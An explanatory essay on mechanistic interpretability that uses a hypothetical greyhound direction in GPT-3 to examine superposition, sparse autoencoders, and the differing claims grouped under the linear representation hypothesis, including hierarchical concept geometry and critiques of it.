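# Is a concept such as a dog breed a single direction in a language model's activations?

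## The greyhound example and the terms it needs

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute which word is likely to come next. Many researchers who study these models' internals think that a concept shows up in the numbers as a direction. If we treat each list as a point in space, the point lies further along a particular line the more strongly the concept is present. They call this the linear representation hypothesis, a name that covers several claims of different strength. The greyhound is a convenient test case because the breed is narrow, belongs to a broader kind ("dog"), and has attributes, such as being thin and fast, that a model might store instead. When GPT-3, the model OpenAI introduced in 2020, processes a sentence about a greyhound, is there one direction in its internal numbers that stands for the breed?

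The greyhound example is hypothetical because GPT-3 is not open to public inspection. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had published the full weights of the earlier GPT-2 (the numbers the model learned in training) but had released GPT-3 through an API, a service that receives text from developers and sends text back. Adam Karvonen uses a similar example in *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders*. Karvonen supposes that a particular list of 12,288 numbers represents "Golden Retriever" in GPT-3, and describes what finding that list would look like.

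OpenAI could run the search itself. In June 2024 it did something similar when it broke GPT-4's internal numbers down into 16 million patterns, as Simon Willison reported in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. For outsiders, the closest model in size is probably Meta's OPT-175B, whose release Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness* contrasts with OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 relatively closed. But two models of the same size may store a breed differently if they were trained separately, so evidence from OPT or any other model applies to GPT-3 only by analogy.

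### Tokens, layers and activations

Before GPT-3 processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The model takes in up to 2,048 tokens at once. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), it has 175 billion weights and 96 layers, and it uses a vector (an ordered list) of 12,288 numbers for each token.

That vector starts as little more than an entry looked up for the token. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part works on each token separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After layer 96, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Here, an activation means the vector for one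 token at one layer. A full-length text produces 96 × 2,048 = 196,608 activations, or about 2.4 billion numbers.

A breed name may span several tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits "greyhound" into "grey" and "hound". GPT-3 computes each token's activations from only that token and the ones before it. The activation at "grey" therefore can't mark the breed unless earlier text has already brought up the dog, since the next word could still be "sky". At "hound", the vector that enters the first layer is the same as it would be if "hound" followed "blood", apart from a marker for its position in the text. The activation can reflect the whole name only after attention has brought in information from "grey".

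A candidate greyhound direction therefore has to be specified by layer and token position, such as layer 40 at the last token of the name. The direction might persist from layer 40 to layer 60, since layers add to the residual stream rather than replacing it, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. The breed might also be represented at later tokens, such as an "it" that refers to the dog.

### Reading one number off a direction

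A direction is a vector of length 1. The dot product of an activation and a direction is a single number that measures how far the activation points along that direction. We calculate it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and the greyhound direction is g = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), whose squared entries add up to 1. A sentence about some other dog produces the activation (1, −2, 2). Its dot product with g is 2/3 − 4/3 + 2/3 = 0, so the activation is perpendicular to g and has no greyhound component. Adding three units of g, which is (2, 2, 1), gives (3, 0, 3), whose dot product with g is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The dot product recovers exactly the amount of g added, however large the rest of the activation is, as long as the rest is perpendicular to g.

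This ease of reading is one reason to expect models to store concepts as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that most of a neural network's computation consists of weighted sums. A dot product is a weighted sum, so a unit in the next layer can read a quantity stored along a direction in one step. If the model stored the breed in a form that a weighted sum couldn't read, it would need extra layers to extract it.

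But there is no reason to expect any one of the 12,288 numbers to represent greyhounds. Elhage and colleagues class the residual stream as a representation whose axes are arbitrary. If we applied an invertible linear map to the coordinates and undid it in the weights that read them, the numbers would be completely different but the model would behave identically. The search therefore has to cover directions at every angle to the axes.

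### More directions than dimensions

A space of 12,288 dimensions has at most 12,288 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that can write about many unrelated subjects presumably needs more directions than that. Superposition is the proposal that a model stores more features (variables that its computation uses) than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

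The cosine measures how much two directions overlap. It equals their dot product, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose the two directions are picked at random. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along axis one, the cosine is the second direction's first coordinate. The second direction's 12,288 squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/12,288. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of that, or about 0.009, which puts the two directions within about half a degree of a right angle.

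The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit depends heavily on how far from perpendicular a pair may be. For a limit of 0.1, a standard bound puts the chance that a random pair exceeds it below 2 × exp(−12,288 × 0.1² / 2), about 4 in 10²⁷. A set of ten trillion random directions would therefore probably contain no pair over the limit. At a limit of 0.05, the same argument guarantees only about 2,000 directions, fewer than the 12,288 perpendicular axes, though careful arrangements do better than random ones. For any fixed limit, the number grows exponentially with the dimension, which is the general result that Elhage and colleagues cite.

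The overlaps add error to the greyhound reading. Suppose 100 other features are active in the same activation, each at strength 1. Their overlaps with the greyhound direction, some positive and some negative, partly cancel and leave an error of about √100 × 0.009 = 0.09. This is small compared with the signal from a real greyhound at strength 1. With 12,288 features active at once, the error would be about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at any one time. The greyhound feature is sparse because most text has nothing to do with greyhounds.

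Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such an arrangement, using networks small enough to check. They generated artificial features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them, with a heavier penalty for errors on the more important ones. The last step of the reconstruction was a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

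With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the network can remove the 0.31 as well by subtracting a constant first. In a larger run, with 20 features and five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU, which kept the five most important features regardless of sparsity.

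So superposition can arise from ordinary training, but it may not do so in a large language model. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. They chose the toy networks' features themselves and so had a complete list, whereas nobody has a list, or even a count, of GPT-3's features.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Suppose all the same that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train to recover the list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the basic recipe. An SAE rebuilds an activation x as

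x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, and each d is a direction from the list, which is called the dictionary. Each f is a number, zero or positive, that sets how much of its direction d to add. Each f and its d together form a latent, where f is the latent's activation value and d is its decoder direction.

The values come from the encoder, the SAE's first half:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

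This is the dot product from the three-dimensional example with a cut-off attached. The encoder reads x along a vector eᵢ and adds a constant cᵢ. If the constant is negative, weak readings fall below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The decoder, the second half, does the adding-up in the formula for x̂. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to make this quantity small over a great many activations:

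loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher picks. Without the penalty, an SAE with a large dictionary could copy its input perfectly and reveal nothing. The penalty makes it worth switching on a latent only if that reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. In the three-dimensional example, switching on a greyhound latent at value 3 removes 3² = 9 from the squared error and adds 3λ to the penalty, so it lowers the total at λ = 1 and raises it at λ = 4. The decoder directions have length 1 because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every f and stretching every d to match, without changing the reconstruction.

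In Karvonen's GPT-3 example, a dictionary four times as large as the activation has 49,152 latents, and researchers typically want fewer than 100 of them to be nonzero for any one token. If decoder direction 317 matched the direction GPT-3 uses for the breed, the SAE would add some amount of that direction to its reconstruction whenever latent 317 was active. The same latent's encoder vector can point in a different direction, and Karvonen gives a median cosine of 0.5 between the two. Karvonen's explanation is that the encoder has to detect the concept while avoiding interference from others, whereas the decoder has to represent it.

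An SAE also covers only one place in the model, so covering all 96 layers of GPT-3 would take 96 SAEs. At this size, their encoders and decoders would hold about 116 billion numbers in total, two thirds as many as GPT-3 itself. Bricken and colleagues studied a far smaller model, a transformer with a single layer. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each, taken from inside the layer rather than from the residual stream.

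### Concept, feature and latent

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for whatever the model itself computes with. Using one word for both presumes that they are the same, which should stay an open question, so it helps to use three separate terms.

A concept is something a person can name, such as "greyhound", whether or not any model represents it. A feature is a variable that the model's own computation uses. For GPT-3 to have a greyhound feature, some quantity inside it would have to correspond to the breed, and later layers would have to use that quantity, for instance to make "track" more likely as the next word. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train after the model is finished.

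Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define. They considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Their objection to the second matters here because that definition would make features concepts by definition, whereas a model may well use variables that nobody has a word for and may lack one for something as familiar as a dog breed.

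A real example shows the difference between a concept, a latent and a feature. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, lists latent 3262 from an SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, at layer 8. GPT-3.5 labelled it as "words related to dog breeds". The concept here is dog breeds, and the latent is number 3262. It remains unclear whether GPT-2 small has a feature for dog breeds, because the label describes the words on which the latent is active but not what later layers do with that part of the activation.

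The SAE's loss doesn't measure this either, because it rewards a faithful and sparse reconstruction and has no term for the model's later layers or output. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of the units an SAE finds, or whether these units are a convenient description after the fact, and they took no side. They noted that similar latents appeared in different models, which is some evidence that the units are more than a convenient description. They also preferred the SAE to stronger algorithms, partly because a stronger one might extract things from the activations that the model cannot access, whereas an SAE is built much like one of the model's own layers. That is a sensible precaution, but the fact that a layer could read a quantity doesn't mean that any layer does.

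For the greyhound, this leaves two questions whose answers can differ. Is the breed one direction in GPT-3's activations, at some layer and token? And would a latent labeled "greyhound", in an SAE trained on those activations, be a feature of GPT-3 itself? GPT-3 could have a greyhound direction that has no matching latent in an SAE with a small dictionary. An SAE could also have a greyhound latent when GPT-3 represents the breed only by combining "dog", "thin" and "racing", with no separate variable for it.

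## What "one direction" can mean

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for at least five different claims, so the greyhound question has at least five meanings. The name has spread quickly: Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Much of that work assumes the hypothesis in order to justify a method and doesn't test it. For GPT-3 and the greyhound, the claims are:

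1. Readable: a linear probe can tell from an activation whether the text is about a greyhound. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold.
2. Steerable: adding a certain vector to the activation makes GPT-3 continue the text as if it were about a greyhound.
3. Single variable: GPT-3 holds the breed as one number, and its later layers use that number.
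4. Additive: the whole activation is a sum of such numbers, each multiplied by its own direction.
5. Universal: everything GPT-3 computes with has this form.

Each of the first four can be true while the next one on the list is false.

### Reading the breed and writing it

Suppose an activation has two entries, and both are 1 when the text is about a greyhound and 0 otherwise. Later layers read only the first entry. A probe that reads the second entry detects the breed every time, but adding 1 to that entry doesn't steer the model, because the output stays the same.

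*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes a weaker kind of readability, where a threshold can detect whether a concept is present, from a stronger kind, where a weighted sum can measure the concept with a small error on every input. Only the stronger kind is reliably useful to a later layer that has to combine concepts. Suppose readings are positive when a concept is present and negative when it is absent, with no limit on their size, and a later unit is meant to detect racing greyhounds by adding the "greyhound" and "racing" readings. A sleeping greyhound might score 10 − 1 = 9, while a racing greyhound with two weak readings scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so no threshold on the total can pick out only the racing greyhounds. If every reading were within 0.1 of its correct value, 1 for present and 0 for absent, a racing greyhound would score at least 1.8 and everything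 else at most 1.2.

A probe's success also depends on which concept the researcher looks for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A poor result for "greyhound" could likewise mean that the model categorizes dogs differently from the researcher.

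In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out how reading and writing are related at a model's last step, where it turns λ, its final vector for the text so far, into word probabilities. Each possible next word y has a vector γ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. The concept has a linear representation if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point in the same direction, written γ̄.

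The reading version follows almost at once. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the logarithm of the odds on "queen" is

λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)),

which is a positive multiple of λ · γ̄. The dot product with γ̄ therefore works as a linear probe for gender.

Writing requires adding a vector λ̄ to λ, which changes the log odds within any word pair by the dot product of λ̄ with that pair's difference. To change only gender, λ̄ should have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French. The reading direction γ̄ need not meet the second condition, so adding it might turn "king" into "queen" and also make French more likely.

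Park and colleagues connect the two vectors by changing the inner product, the rule that multiplies two vectors into a number and so fixes lengths and angles. The usual rule is the dot product, but u · Mv also works for any suitable matrix M. They choose M so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, and call the result a causal inner product. They prove that multiplying γ̄ by this M gives the writing vector λ̄. In practice, they estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. This estimate assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, one concept's value gives no information about the value of a concept that can vary independently of it. Even with this assumption, the conditions leave one free number per dimension, which Park and colleagues set by convention.

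"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts on Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights. For 26 of them, pairs of words that differ in the concept lined up with its direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. When the prompt was "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

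The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than the alignment. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry almost everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict it. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can make them more so. Lee and colleagues add that the proofs cover only the final layer, whereas in experiments probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. The proofs therefore don't guarantee anything about a greyhound direction at layer 40 of GPT-3.

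### A breed has no opposite

Gender suits this method because many word pairs share the same change. For "greyhound" there is no obvious second word. Suppose word vectors have three entries, for being a greyhound, for weight and for speed:

- greyhound: (1, 3, 5)
- pug: (0, 1, 1)
- Great Dane: (0, 6, 3)

Greyhound minus pug is (1, 2, 4), and greyhound minus Great Dane is (1, −3, 2). Both differences include the step from "not a greyhound" to "greyhound", but they are about 80 degrees apart because each also includes the other ways the two dogs differ. Their average, (1, −0.5, 3), is greyhound minus the average of pug and Great Dane, and it would change if we added a whippet.

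*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one word pair can stand for several concepts. It also notes that both words must be single tokens, which would rule out "greyhound" in a model that splits the word in two. Another difficulty is that Park and colleagues assume the next word indicates the concept's value. "Queen" indicates gender, but a sentence about a greyhound may continue with "ran", which doesn't indicate the breed. In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues extend the method to concepts without a natural contrast, such as whether the output is about an animal.

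### Angles that depend on the coordinates

Park and colleagues had to choose an inner product because training doesn't determine one. We can apply an invertible linear map to the word vectors and undo it in the text vectors without changing any word probability, and the training objective depends only on those probabilities.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect on angles. Suppose a model represents "greyhound" by adding (1, 0) to its activation and "racing" by adding (0, 1), so the two directions are perpendicular. The next layer reads the breed with weights (1, 0) and racing with weights (0, 1). A text with three units of "greyhound" and two of "racing" has the activation (3, 2), so the layer reads 3 for the breed and 2 for racing.

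We can now replace every activation (a, b) with (a + b, b). The greyhound direction is still (1, 0), but one unit of "racing" is now (1, 1), so the angle between them has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees. We then change the weights that read the breed to (1, −1) and keep the racing weights the same. The text's activation is now (5, 2), and the layer reads 5 − 2 = 3 for the breed and 2 for racing, as before. The same is true of every other text, since (a + b) − b = a, so the model's output is identical.

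After the change, reading "greyhound" and writing it also require different vectors. In the old coordinates, (1, 0) worked for both. In the new ones, adding (1, 0) still adds one unit of "greyhound", but a probe that used (1, 0) would return 5 instead of 3.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue from this kind of freedom that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we treat two representations as the same whenever an invertible linear map and a shift turn one into the other, we can still ask whether several differences are parallel, or whether a linear probe can detect the breed, but angles have no fixed value. To talk about angles, we have to allow only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling. To talk about lengths, such as how much of a steering vector to add,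 we must also exclude rescaling. So "the greyhound is one direction" can be true in any coordinates, but "the greyhound direction is nearly perpendicular to the racing direction" has a definite meaning only once we choose an inner product.

How freely we can change a real model's coordinates without affecting its output depends on where in the model we change them. In GPT-3's residual stream, each layer first rescales the vector it receives by the spread of its entries, and most changes of coordinates would disturb that step. An attention head computes two short vectors from each activation, a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. We can stretch all the queries and shrink all the keys to match, and the output stays exactly the same, even if we stretch some dimensions more than others. Uneven stretching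 generally changes the cosine between two keys, so that cosine can't be a property of what the model computes.

Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model. They accept this, but reply that anyone who generalises must show that the angles recur across training runs. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give some reason to expect ordinary angles to be informative. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, they studied a simplified setting in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word. They showed that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights, tends to give each concept a consistent direction and can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. A breed fits that setting less well than gender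 does, because it is one option among hundreds.

### One number or a position among breeds

Adding a vector can make a model write about a breed even if the model has no separate variable for that breed. For example, a model might place slender, fast breeds along an arc in a plane, with the greyhound at 0 degrees, the whippet at 30 and the saluki at 60. The angle would set the breed, and the distance from the origin would set how strongly it is present. Adding a vector at 0 degrees to an activation that doesn't represent a dog would then make the model write about a greyhound. But the model's variable would be the position in the plane, which takes two numbers to specify, and the greyhound would be only one of the angles it can have.

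Cases like this led Anthropic to revise its definition of a linear representation. Elhage and colleagues had called a representation linear if features correspond to directions and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Their co-author Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Anthropic now uses the term for the second claim, which means that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors and represents a more intense feature by scaling its vector up. The arc of breeds can satisfy both conditions, because each breed lies on its own ray from the origin and moving outwards along that ray strengthens the breed's representation.

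Olah argued that probing and steering results support mathematical linearity but not one-dimensionality, because a researcher who probes for one fixed meaning needs only one ray, whether that ray is a whole feature or part of a larger arc. He also considered mathematical linearity more important. If some features have several dimensions, most existing methods need little change, but if features don't add and scale, basic questions such as how to interpret a model's weights are open again. He presented the definition as provisional and left open whether to add a third condition, that a linear function can read each feature's intensity with little noise.

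A feature can also be one-dimensional without scaling in Olah's sense. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes directions along which position encodes a value, such as a cosine. Doubling the position gives a different cosine, not a stronger version of the same one. A direction for a dog's weight would work the same way, since doubling 30 kilograms gives a 60-kilogram dog, not more certainty about a 30-kilogram one.

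### Sums of variables

Even if the breed is a single variable, the activation may not be a sum of separate directions for breed and other features. Let g be 1 for a greyhound and 0 for any other dog, and let c be positive for a dark coat and negative for a light one. Suppose the model stores (g, −c) for greyhounds and (g, c) for other dogs. The first entry holds the breed as one number, which later layers can read and change. But a dark coat raises the second entry for a pug and lowers it for a greyhound, so coat colour has no single direction, and the activation isn't g times one direction plus c times another.

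We could make the sum work by choosing other variables, such as "coat colour of a greyhound" and "coat colour of another dog", with opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues accept this, noting that whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as a feature, and that even apparently non-linear examples can be linear with "more exotic features". We therefore learn little from the additive claim unless we restrict the choice of variables.

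Sparsity is one such restriction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes an activation as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of the matrix A are the directions and z(x) lists the variables' values for the text x. None of these values is negative, and at most K are above zero. The paper proves that if the variables occur in a rich enough range of combinations, any other efficient list of directions either matches the original or needs at least 2K active variables for some text. If GPT-3 never had more than 50 features active at once, a list that left out one of them would need 100 or more on some text. The theorem would thus give a definite meaning to "the greyhound is on the list", but it assumes that the activation is a sparse weighted sum of directions.

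Even when an activation is a sum of feature directions, a probe may not be able to tell which features are active. Suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, each 120 degrees from the other two. If all three features are active at strength 1, the directions add up to zero, which is the same activation as when none of them is active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore treats linear representation and linear readability as separate properties.

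### Some features or all of them

Even if every activation is a sum, the model may compute with something that isn't a term in any of those sums. Consider "The greyhound chased the whippet." If the activation at the full stop is "greyhound" plus "whippet" plus "chasing", it is the same as for "The whippet chased the greyhound." *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this a "bag of features" model and points out that most computer programs use far more complex data structures. A language model could distinguish the two sentences by adding a term for "greyhound as chaser" to the sum. Or it could represent each dog at its own token and use attention to work out from the word order who chased whom, in which case the relation between the dogs isn't a term in any activation's sum.

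Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, adds in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that a model may contain knowledge it doesn't represent as a variable. He takes the point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program needs some representation of the board, but its knowledge of how a knight moves can lie entirely in how it processes the board. Similarly, GPT-3's knowledge that greyhounds outrun pugs could lie in its weights without ever appearing as a direction in its activations.

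Smith distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. He considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They count several findings against the strong version, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Those circles refute the strong version only if each feature has to be one-dimensional, because Olah's definition allows a circular feature as long as it can be added to other features and scaled.

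Even if the weak or the strong version is true, GPT-3 may not have a direction for greyhounds. The weak version allows GPT-3 to have thousands of features that are directions without the greyhound being one of them. Under the strong version, any greyhound feature in GPT-3 is very probably a direction, but GPT-3 may not have a greyhound feature.

Going from "features are directions" to "there is a greyhound direction" requires something like what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction stands for one thing a person can understand in isolation. This assumption is independent of linearity. A model could store a counter for some internal procedure along a direction, and nobody would recognise it from the texts on which it is active. Smith also doubts that there is a natural list of simple concepts for the directions to match. He asks, "Are both dog and greyhound simple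 concepts?" and wonders whether a network should give them separate features or treat one as a variation of the other. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that it had anticipated a move away from the strong version in work on sparse autoencoders.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim should name the model, the layer, the concept and the set of texts, and state whether the claim is about formation (the concept becomes readable) or use (later computation depends on it). A probe with 2% error at layer 40 of GPT-3 would support the claim that "greyhound" is readable there, on texts like those in the test, but it would not be evidence that GPT-3 uses what the probe reads.

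If adding a vector to the activations makes the model write about greyhounds without changing unrelated things such as the language it writes in, later layers must respond to that vector. But steering would give the same result if the vector were one position on an arc of breeds, or a combination of attributes such as "thin" and "fast". To support the claim that the breed is a single variable, a researcher would have to show that one number accounts for the breed's effects on the output. Changing that number should change all of those effects together, and removing it should leave the model no other way to recover the breed.

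Evidence for the additive claim has to concern whole activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that rebuilds each one accurately from a few directions supports the claim, but only if its dictionary is reasonably small. As Smith notes, an SAE with unlimited latents could learn one for every training example. An accurate SAE at one layer doesn't settle the universal claim, which covers every layer and everything the model does between them. A single well-established exception would refute the universal claim, which no number of successful examples could prove.

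## How a breed is placed under "dog" and "animal"

A text about a greyhound is also about a dog and about an animal. If GPT-3 represents all three concepts with vectors, those vectors are presumably related, and we need to know how before we can say which vector represents "greyhound". Park et al. make the most detailed proposal in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the method of counterfactual word pairs to concepts that have no opposite. As in the earlier work, they study only the model's last step and measure lengths and angles with the causal inner product.

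### Concepts as vectors with a length

Park et al. treat a concept as a set of words. "Greyhound" is a child of "dog" because every word for a greyhound is also a word for a dog. In their account, adding an animal vector to the text's vector should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". If it did, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

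A word's score is the dot product of its vector and the text's vector. The log odds between two words are the difference between their scores. If adding the animal vector to the text's vector leaves the odds between any two animal words unchanged, it must raise all their scores by the same amount. It must also change the scores of all other words by one common amount, which we can make zero by choosing a suitable origin for the word vectors. In this idealised picture, "cat" and "dog" are equally animal words, and "sofa" isn't one at all. Park et al. expect training to achieve this only approximately, with the changes in score clustering around the two values.

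The gender direction had no natural length, but this common amount lets us set one for each concept's vector. Park et al. scale the vector so that adding it raises the scores of the concept's words by the square of the vector's length. Once the lengths are fixed, we can add and subtract concept vectors. For example, adding the bird vector and subtracting the mammal vector moves the output from mammals to birds.

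The step from a parent concept to its child is the child's vector minus the parent's. The step from "dog" to "greyhound" separates greyhounds from other dogs. Adding the dog vector shouldn't change the odds between greyhounds and other dogs, so the dog vector is perpendicular to this step under the causal inner product. By the same argument, the step from "animal" to "dog" is perpendicular to the animal vector. The two steps are also perpendicular to each other.

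Sibling concepts, such as the breeds of dog, form a simplex, which is a triangle for three siblings, a tetrahedron for four, and a shape with k − 1 dimensions for k. Park et al. prove this for siblings to which the model can assign any mix of probabilities. If the greyhound, the whippet and the saluki lay on one straight line, no movement along it could make the saluki more likely without changing the odds between the other two. Similarly, four breeds can't lie on a flat arc at the model's last step if the model can produce every mix of their probabilities, because the corners of a tetrahedron don't all lie in one plane. Two hundred breeds would need only 199 of GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions.

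### Two candidates for "the greyhound direction"

Four made-up vectors show what this implies for the breed:

- animal: (3, 0, 0, 0)
- dog: (3, 2, 0, 0)
- greyhound: (3, 2, 1, 0)
- poodle: (3, 2, −0.5, 0.87)

Each child vector has its parent's entries plus something in a new dimension. The greyhound and dog vectors have a dot product of 9 + 4 = 13 and lengths of √14 and √13, so their cosine is 0.96. The greyhound and poodle vectors have a dot product of 9 + 4 − 0.5 = 12.5 and a cosine of 0.89. All three vectors point in much the same direction because most of each one is "animal" and "dog".

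The step from dog to greyhound is (0, 0, 1, 0). It is perpendicular to the dog vector, and it is at 120 degrees to the step from dog to poodle (a cosine of −0.5). Its cosine with the whole greyhound vector is only 0.27, an angle of about 74 degrees, yet "the greyhound direction" could mean the direction of either one. The dog vector has a cosine of 0.96 with the whole greyhound vector, so a researcher who found a direction with that cosine might have found nothing more specific than "dog".

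The two candidates also have different effects when we add them to a text's vector. In the idealised theory, the whole greyhound vector raises the scores of greyhound words by its squared length, 14, and doesn't change the scores of other words. The dog vector raises the scores of all dog words by 13. The last step is the greyhound vector minus the dog vector, so it raises greyhound words by 14 − 13 = 1, lowers all other dog words (including "dog" itself) by 13, and doesn't affect "cat". The whole vector and the last step both move the odds from poodle towards greyhound by 14. But if the text was going to mention a cat, the whole vector moves the odds between greyhound and cat by 14, and the last step moves them by only 1. Someone who tested the last step on a text about cats could wrongly conclude that steering had failed.

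Similarly, Park et al. note that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with separate latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have to distinguish nearly parallel vectors. They suggest that latents for "animal" and for the steps from it to "mammal" and "bird" would be easier to distinguish and just as easy to interpret.

### The test on WordNet

To test the theory, Park et al. used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds. They assigned each WordNet concept all the words below it, and kept the concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion weights. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. For each concept, they looked for a vector that separates the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary and has a similar dot product with each of those words.

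Park et al. estimated each noun vector from 70% of the concept's words and checked it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector for "treaty", the held-out words fell to about 0. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a model from Meta. This is good evidence that words of one kind share a component in the output vectors.

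Another experiment added a vector that should move the output from plants to animals. On average, the log odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.13, while the log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so individual word pairs often moved by about one unit in either direction. The change in log odds doesn't depend on the input text, so the result describes Gemma's word vectors and not how Gemma processes a sentence.

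To test whether the steps are perpendicular, Park et al. computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the step to its child, and found values close to 0 across the hierarchy. With the ordinary dot product instead, the cosines were not close to 0. SAEs are usually trained with ordinary distances, under which the steps are not perpendicular to the parent vectors.

### How much the right angles prove

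In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues question whether these angles show anything about meaning. Using Park et al.'s code, they got similar pictures for emotion words, nonsense categories filled with random objects, and untrained word vectors. They also found that "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, although they had expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

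They explain this with a vocabulary of six made-up words whose vectors are all perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose we declare that a, b and c form a category. Its vector is their average, (a + b + c)/3, and the step from the category to a is (2a − b − c)/3. The dot product of the two is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0, so the step is perpendicular to the category's vector even though the category means nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c, which makes the step −b − c and the dot product −2, but Park et al.'s rule for lengths requires the average.) Gemma's word vectors can't all be perpendicular, since it has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions. But the rescaling behind the causal inner product brings them closer to perpendicular, so we should expect something close to this result for any category.

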